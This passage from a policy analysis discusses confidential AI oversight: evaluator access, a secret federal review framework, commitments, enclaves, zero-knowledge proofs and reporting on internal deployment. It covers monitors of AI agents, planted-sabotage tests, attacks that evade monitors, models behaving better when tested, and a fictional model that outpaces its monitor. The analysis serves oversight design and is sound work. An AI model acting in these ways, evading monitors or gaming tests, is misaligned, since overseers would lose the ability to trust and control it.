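The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives an evaluator access still has to control who shares what information, or it can't enforce its confidentiality agreements. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious, because they can't see the evidence and may not know what they are allowed to share. An employee in doubt will probably tell the evaluator less, and the evaluator won't know what was left out.

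The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might not have helped, since they cover reports of violations to the attorney general and METR is a private nonprofit. A disclosure law could extend them to answers given in good faith to an authorised evaluator. The access agreement could also name the few subjects that staff may not discuss, such as the details of a planned training run, and allow everything else. If an employee strayed onto a forbidden subject, the evaluator would have to keep the information confidential. Companies would lose some control over their secrets, but the evaluator is already bound to protect much of what it sees.

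### A government review with secret rules

The federal government's arrangement for testing models before release is far more secretive than METR's work. In June 2026, President Trump directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to write a framework for this testing (Executive Order 14409). Under the framework, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in an opinion piece, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, that the White House decided to keep the framework secret.

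Participation is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the government had other ways to apply pressure. While officials were still writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to models, but the government published no criteria for choosing them. It also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

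Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. The government released 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. The pages show that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions, but they contain almost nothing about the rules. The lawsuit continues. A judge in such a case may read withheld pages in private and order their release, so the court is one of the few outside bodies that can check this overseer.

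The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, but that doesn't explain why the rules are secret too. De Mooy points out that American export controls have long stated in public which encryption strengths and computer speeds need a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The five questions concern procedure:

- Which abilities make a model subject to review?
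- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public be told, and when?

An attacker gains practically nothing from the answers. De Mooy would also have the reviewers publish yearly counts of reviews, their length and their outcomes, and would require a report to Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) if they failed to do so. One of the proposals is riskier because it would let a model go ahead by default when the review period ended, unless the government invoked another legal power. That protects developers from endless delay, but a dangerous model might get through because an understaffed agency hadn't finished its review. A short extension, which the agency would have to announce and explain, would be safer.

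Choosing the NSA adds to the problem, because an intelligence service may want to use the weaknesses it finds. An inspector general with the right technical staff could check whether the reviewers reported each weakness to the developer. The inspector would have to see the secret findings, but could publish how many there were and how many the government had withheld from the developer.

### Fixing a document in advance

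A confidential overseer has to rely on the documents it receives, and a developer could rewrite them before anyone looks. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It works like a sealed envelope left with a witness:

1. The developer writes the document, for example the test result that would make it delay a release.
2. It adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint.
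3. It publishes the fingerprint, or sends it to the overseer, and keeps the document.
4. Later it gives the document and the random number to the overseer, who runs the same procedure. If the fingerprints match, the document hasn't changed.

Changing a single comma in a document produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two documents with the same one. The random number prevents a rival from working out a short document's contents by trial and error. For example, if the document contains only a training-compute figure between 10^25 and 10^28 operations, given to two significant digits, there are just 270 possibilities. Without the random number, a rival could fingerprint all of them in a moment and see which one matched.

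Commitments require almost no resources, and they would fit well with the state laws that make developers keep unredacted originals for five years. If a developer had to file the original's fingerprint with each redacted report, it couldn't later alter the original undetected before showing it to an investigator.

The method does not show that the document was true when the developer wrote it. It also doesn't force the developer to reveal the document later, so the law has to require that. A developer could also cheat by committing to ten different pass marks and later revealing whichever one its model had met. The overseer can prevent this by accepting only one commitment for each test, registered before the test begins.

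### Testing on a machine that neither side can read

Evaluators and developers often both have something to hide. The evaluator wants to protect its test questions, and the developer wants to protect its model or its training data. A secure enclave, a sealed area inside a computer chip, lets them combine the two. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read it. A test would go like this:

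1. Both sides inspect the testing program and agree on what it may output, for example one overall score.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip takes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature, which tells them that a genuine enclave is running the program they agreed on.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
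5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest.

The same procedure could let an overseer search a developer's training data without revealing the search terms. The program would return only the number of matches.

Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, inside enclaves. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Agreeing on the program and adapting a frontier model, spread over many chips, to run inside enclaves is likely to be a larger burden than the slowdown.

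Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and physical access is a serious weakness. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from leading enclaves using equipment costing under $1,000. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. If the test runs in the developer's own data centre, the party being checked has that access. A neutral site would reduce this danger, but the developer would have to send its model there, even if only in encrypted form.

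The agreed output can leak information too. An evaluator who can run the test without limit, one question at a time, can extract much of the model's knowledge. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of runs as well as the kind of answer. Running the test in an enclave also doesn't prove that the developer loaded the model its staff and customers use.

### Proving which model gave an answer

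A zero-knowledge proof can help with that last problem, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is almost certain that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

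Anthropic and several academic collaborators applied a more elaborate proof of this kind to a language model, using a system called FlashProve that is described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The developer first commits to the model's weights, much as it would commit to a document. For each answer the model then gives, the developer generates a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The person checking the proof never sees the weights.

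An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers get the same model it tested. A developer would then find it much harder to submit a well-behaved version for testing and sell a different one. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the costs:

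| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Download the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Generate proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Download the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

This took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A large service therefore could not prove every answer, but it could prove the answers in a safety test. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours.

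An overseer could also check a random sample of answers from ordinary use. If the developer had to generate proofs for one answer in a thousand, its computing bill would rise by about 7%. If it secretly answered 1% of requests with a different model, a random sample of 500 answers would have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one of those answers. The check works only if the developer must record every answer before learning which ones the overseer will pick.

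FlashProve is a prototype with gaps that its makers acknowledge. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The methods also depend on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms contain the weaknesses they announced in December. Enclaves usually sign their statements with conventional digital signatures. Any law that relies on such tools should therefore let the overseer replace an algorithm quickly.

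A proof that an answer came from certain weights doesn't show whether those weights are safe or how the developer trained them, so the overseer still has to test the model. The same limit would apply to a proof about training compute. A developer could in principle commit to its chip records and prove that they add up to between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, without revealing the exact total. The proof would confirm the addition, but not that the records covered every chip, so someone would still have to visit the data centres and count the chips.

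## Expert proposals on which item goes to whom and in how much detail

An overseer that can check facts in confidence still has to decide which facts to ask for. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting duties should be quite specific because it is already fairly clear what information a government needs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, divide that information into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations, and propose sharing it with government, other developers and independent experts. They are unsure whether anyone outside government should see alignment techniques, which developers use to give a model the goals they intend, because these techniques reduce risk but also make the model more capable.

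California and New York have since passed laws that require regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment, but neither law lists the facts a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to fill that gap.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if staff use it for "privileged" tasks, which shape the company's research, development or core computer systems. Some earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. The wider definition is better for reporting, since a released model with access to the training code can damage the next model as easily as an unreleased one. Their 15 questions fall into four categories:

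| Category | What the developer would report | What an overseer would learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing these models use; jumps in areas such as hacking | How dangerous internal models may be and how fast they are improving | Rivals learn the research strategy, or speed up in response |
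| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | How much damage a mistake could do | Rivals learn working methods; weak oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors and other controls; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model | Whether the protection suits the risk | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the controls |
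| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; behaviour the developer watches for and its planned response; how it updates its rules; who has access | Whether the company would catch a problem and act on it | Embarrassment; less self-examination; excuses based on rivals' weaker rules |

For most of these risks, they recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a developer could tell the regulator immediately which family a new model belongs to and tell the public a little later. They also distinguish alignment training from safeguards, because a general account of how a developer trains its model to behave well seldom shows anyone how to break in, while the design of a particular monitor might. This largely answers the security side of the question Kolt and colleagues left open, but a rival might still want the training method.

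A harder risk to deal with is that developers may examine their own practices less closely if they must disclose what they find, much as firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model stop testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping these internal reviews confidential, but requiring a minimum set of them would probably reduce the risk more.

They accept that answering all 15 questions has costs, and would start with four:

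1. **Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?** Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice already have to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so they need most of this information anyway.
2. **How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in risky areas?** Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks already cover internal models that go well beyond the public ones.
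3. **What safety measures apply to internal models?** OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, and Anthropic has promised central logs that bring worrying behaviour to light.
4. **What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?** The answer costs little to provide and could reveal a gap in oversight.

The share of changes under review is the most useful of these because a company can't obscure a number with vague wording. But the regulator also needs the total number of changes. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a week and humans review 80% of them. A year later, the agents make 10,000 a week and humans review 60%. The share has fallen by only a quarter, but the number of unreviewed changes has risen from 200 to 4,000. The public could see only the share, since the total would show rivals how much work the agents do.

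The four priority questions don't cover whether the safeguards work. The full list includes a question about attempts to defeat them, which a regulator should also treat as a priority.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, because agents can do research for months without any release to prompt a new card. They would require a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, so the timing depends on what counts as significant. They mention a proposal to report whenever something invalidates the developer's previous safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. A large jump in ability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change would need little more than a confirmation. Developers would still report every new privileged use. Because the developer decides whether its own safety case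 has failed, a regulator could add a trigger that is harder to dispute, such as a set rise in the model's score on a hacking test.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose requiring a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would cover the means, motive and opportunity for the AI to misbehave on its own and for employees to misuse it. Information about the employee threat would go mainly to regulators. This is sensible because a description of who has access to the model would help a spy choose whom to approach.

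Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That is too optimistic, given that METR twice found Anthropic's private evidence less reassuring than its public text. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the staff time required, and they leave the exact split between public and private items to future work. They also worry that developers may treat their list as the most they need to report.

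### How much of the research AI does

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. They rate each for how easily a company could collect it and how sensitive it would be to share. These six show the range:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
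| Share of planted sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing between training, internal use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High |

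The ratings are judgements informed by a preliminary workshop and survey of experts, not measurements of what rivals could do with the figures. For the last four metrics in the table, Chan and colleagues want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

The sabotage test is the best candidate for publication. A company instructs a model to spoil experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a sealed copy of its systems, then counts how many attempts its oversight catches. The overall percentage caught gives attackers little help, provided the company doesn't say which kinds of attack got through. It provides some evidence that the safeguards work, which most published reports lack, but it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

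Most of the 14 metrics show automation only after it has happened, and they could miss a sudden change. If AI does every part of the research except choosing its direction, how fast people choose may still limit progress. Automating that last step could suddenly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. Companies might also understate their automation because they fear government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent groups to help check the figures.

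A regulator also needs to know what to do when a reported metric reaches a worrying level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues do not say how much automation is too much, and that Anthropic has published similar metrics without saying what values would trigger limits. Each developer could state these values in advance, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for safety tests.

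### Calls for less disclosure, and for more

Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in start-ups, wants much less disclosure. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the firm, Perault argues that a large company can spread the work of compliance over thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have even one. The paper says that different rules in 50 states would worsen the start-ups' disadvantage and leave the market to the biggest companies. Perault also thinks that forcing developers to speculate about future harm violates the First Amendment.

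The alternative is a short public fact sheet that lists the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, its scores on standard tests, links to its terms of service, and the location of the company's headquarters. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would not have to describe how the original was trained, which is reasonable because the start-up doesn't have that information.

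The cost argument is strong for small companies but weak against the current state laws, which put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those laws already require little more than such a fact sheet from smaller frontier developers. The sheet would help customers choose a product, but it can't replace safety reporting because it contains nothing about dangerous abilities, safeguards or incidents. Perault's legal point is more useful, and is a reason to prefer factual questions such as "What share of changes does a human review?"

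Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that developers write most current disclosures themselves, and gives high priority to requiring them to accept more outside evaluators. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to be audited.

That may change, because in November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists wider incident reporting, more transparency about automated AI research, a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. OpenAI had already asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for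 California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The shutdown power would make prompt reporting more important, because officials would need to know that a model exists before they could shut it down.

The Carnegie report on SB 53, which Singer and colleagues published eight days before the recommendations, focuses on making the existing law work. It identifies three early decisions that will shape oversight for years: which companies the rules cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

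The need for evaluators may be the hardest to meet, because few people have the skills. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A regulator that can't match the companies' salaries may have to share evaluators with other governments. Sorting incident reports well matters as much as collecting them, because more reports without more staff could make oversight worse.

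### Who would get what

The table below combines these proposals with current law. "Law" marks a duty that at least one government has enacted, "Proposal" marks a published recommendation, and "Inference" marks an arrangement that follows from the evidence on drillers, attackers and company filings. An on-site reviewer is an authorised outsider who reads material on the developer's premises without taking copies.

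| Item | Public | Regulator | On-site reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inference: a tenfold range, at release | Law (EU): estimate accurate to within 30%, on request | Inference: the chip records behind the estimate, at any time |
| Architecture | Proposal (Charnock and colleagues): relation to public models, after a short delay | Law (EU): size and design, on request | Inference: full plans, when a safety question depends on them |
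| Training data | Law (California): general summary, by release. Inference: dangerous topics removed, by release | Inference: how the filters work, before release | Inference: searches of the data with hidden search terms, before release |
| Evaluation results | Law (California): summary, by release | Law (EU): full report, by release | Law (Illinois, from 2028): unredacted report, yearly. Inference: transcripts, soon after the test |
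| Evaluation methods | Proposal (McCaslin and colleagues): number of questions, one example, human scores and pass mark, at release | Inference: full procedure and computing limits, before the test | Proposal (McCaslin and colleagues): details too sensitive to publish, by release |
| Safeguards | Proposal (Charnock and colleagues): general description, every 90 days. Inference: old weaknesses, after repair | Proposal (Charnock and colleagues): details and results of attempts to defeat them, every 90 days | Inference: permission to attack them, at any time |
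| Internal deployment | Proposal (Charnock and colleagues): summary of tasks and oversight, every 90 days or on significant change | Law (California): risk summary, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Inference: random sample of agents' logs, at any time |
| Incidents | Law (California): yearly totals without company names, from 2027 | Law (California): short statement within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Inference: full logs, once the developer has contained the problem |

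Current law mostly covers disclosure to the public and the regulator, so most entries in the reviewer's column are inferences. Review is also the most expensive option, because skilled people have to spend weeks at each company. If money is short, it should go toward reviewing safeguards and internal deployment, where written summaries are hardest to check.

California does have one source of incident reports that developers don't control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the state's emergency office must also let the public report critical safety incidents. The owner of a hacked computer system could therefore alert the state before the developer does, if the owner can tell that an AI model was responsible.

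### Adjusting the detail

A range hides an exact figure, and the best ranges match the decision the reader has to make. Charnock and colleagues ask whether agents work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A regulator can tell from the answer whether a person could step in, while a rival learns little about the company's methods. The regulator should set the boundaries, because a developer could otherwise choose ranges that make it look good. Frequent reports make the exact figure easier to guess. If the share of changes under human review moves from 50–75% to 25–50% within a week, readers can guess that it is now close to 50%.

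Ratios hide the size of a company's operations, but readers can sometimes estimate it using other information. Chan and colleagues define the capital share of research as computing costs divided by total research spending. Suppose a developer reports a share of 80%, and a rival uses public staff profiles to estimate that the developer spends $2 billion on research besides computing. That $2 billion is the other 20%, so the developer spends about $8 billion on computing.

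An average of four developers protects each of them better than an average of two, but not completely. If four developers devote an average of 35% of their computing to internal use, one that devotes 20% can work out that its three rivals average 40%, though not which of them is highest. An average can also hide the company that most needs attention. If three developers review 95% of changes and the fourth reviews 15%, the average is still 75%. Publishing the lowest figure without a name would give a better warning, but others in the industry may guess whose it is.

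Delayed disclosure suits facts that lose commercial value faster than safety value. A description of how a company organised its agents last year may be of little use to rivals but still help researchers explain an accident. Delay does not suit reports of hacking ability, which grows so quickly that a warning six months late would be out of date. It is also less suitable for metrics that show automation only after it has happened.

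The disclosure date for a weakness in a safeguard should depend on when a repair has been independently tested, with a deadline as in coordinated disclosure. After 90 days, for example, the developer might have to explain the delay to the regulator, which would then decide whether to warn the public that an unrepaired weakness exists.

### A fictional model with a jump in hacking ability

Suppose Ostrel, a large developer in California, starts using a new model internally and has no plans to release it. The model is much better at hacking than Ostrel's public models. Under current law, the state might learn about the risk from a confidential summary up to three months later, and the public would get no model report unless Ostrel released the model. Such a period of private use is realistic, since Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally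 for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Under the arrangement in the table, with a large jump in ability as the trigger, Ostrel would write to the regulator within two days:

> Our new model took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. Our best public model succeeded once. We limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at the limit. We used about 4 × 10^26 operations to train the model. About 300 employees can use it, and its agents work for up to nine hours without human direction. They make 6,000 changes a week to our training code, and experts review 35% of them. When we planted 200 attacks in the agents' work, our monitor missed 12. The agents will have no internet access until we repair the monitor. If the repaired monitor misses more than 2%, we will stop using the model.

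The regulator can see that the ability is real, that 3,900 changes a week go unreviewed and that the monitor misses 6% of planted attacks. It doesn't learn how those attacks got past the monitor, so someone who stole its files couldn't repeat them. But it can't verify Ostrel's claim that the agents are offline. It also can't tell whether "review" means an hour's work or a quick glance, or whether the planted attacks resemble anything the model would really do.

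An on-site reviewer would arrive within a week, with these terms:

> You may read the transcripts of all ten network attempts and the 12 attacks that our monitor missed. You may question staff, take random samples of the agents' logs and attack the repaired monitor for two weeks. You may not remove copies. You will send your conclusions directly to the regulator, and say publicly whether the evidence you had to withhold made you more or less worried.

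The reviewer can check the internet connection, see what a typical code review involves and find out whether the model cheated in the network test. If one work session in 200 contains an unauthorised attempt to reach another computer, a random sample of 500 sessions has a 92% chance of including at least one such session. If the rate is one session in 10,000, the chance is only 5%. The reviewer could miss rare but serious behaviour, and might also misjudge a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them.

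Two weeks after the internal launch, once the reviewer has confirmed that the model's weights are well protected, Ostrel would publish a shorter notice:

> We are using an unreleased model that is far better at hacking than our public models. It took over a simulated company network with no active defenders in 8 of 10 attempts. Our best public model succeeded once. Employees use the new model for programming and safety research. We found weaknesses in how we monitor it and are fixing them. An outside reviewer is checking our work. Organisations should install security updates promptly.

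Network owners get a warning while few people have access to such a model. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, as AISI found for earlier models, the owners have some time to prepare. Readers still can't judge how serious the monitoring weaknesses are or how the model would perform against a defended network. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% would fit the result. Another drawback is that thieves learn from the notice that the model is worth stealing, and rivals learn that this level of ability is possible.

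Suppose the repaired monitor then misses 1 of 200 new attacks that the reviewer plants. Ostrel could publish both results and a general description of the old weakness, which would help other developers check their own monitors. Ostrel has promised to stop using the model if the monitor misses 10. The regulator could try to have Ostrel fined for breaking that promise if the promise was in its published framework, but none of the three state laws lets officials order the model shut down. California's November recommendations would give officials that power in an emergency.
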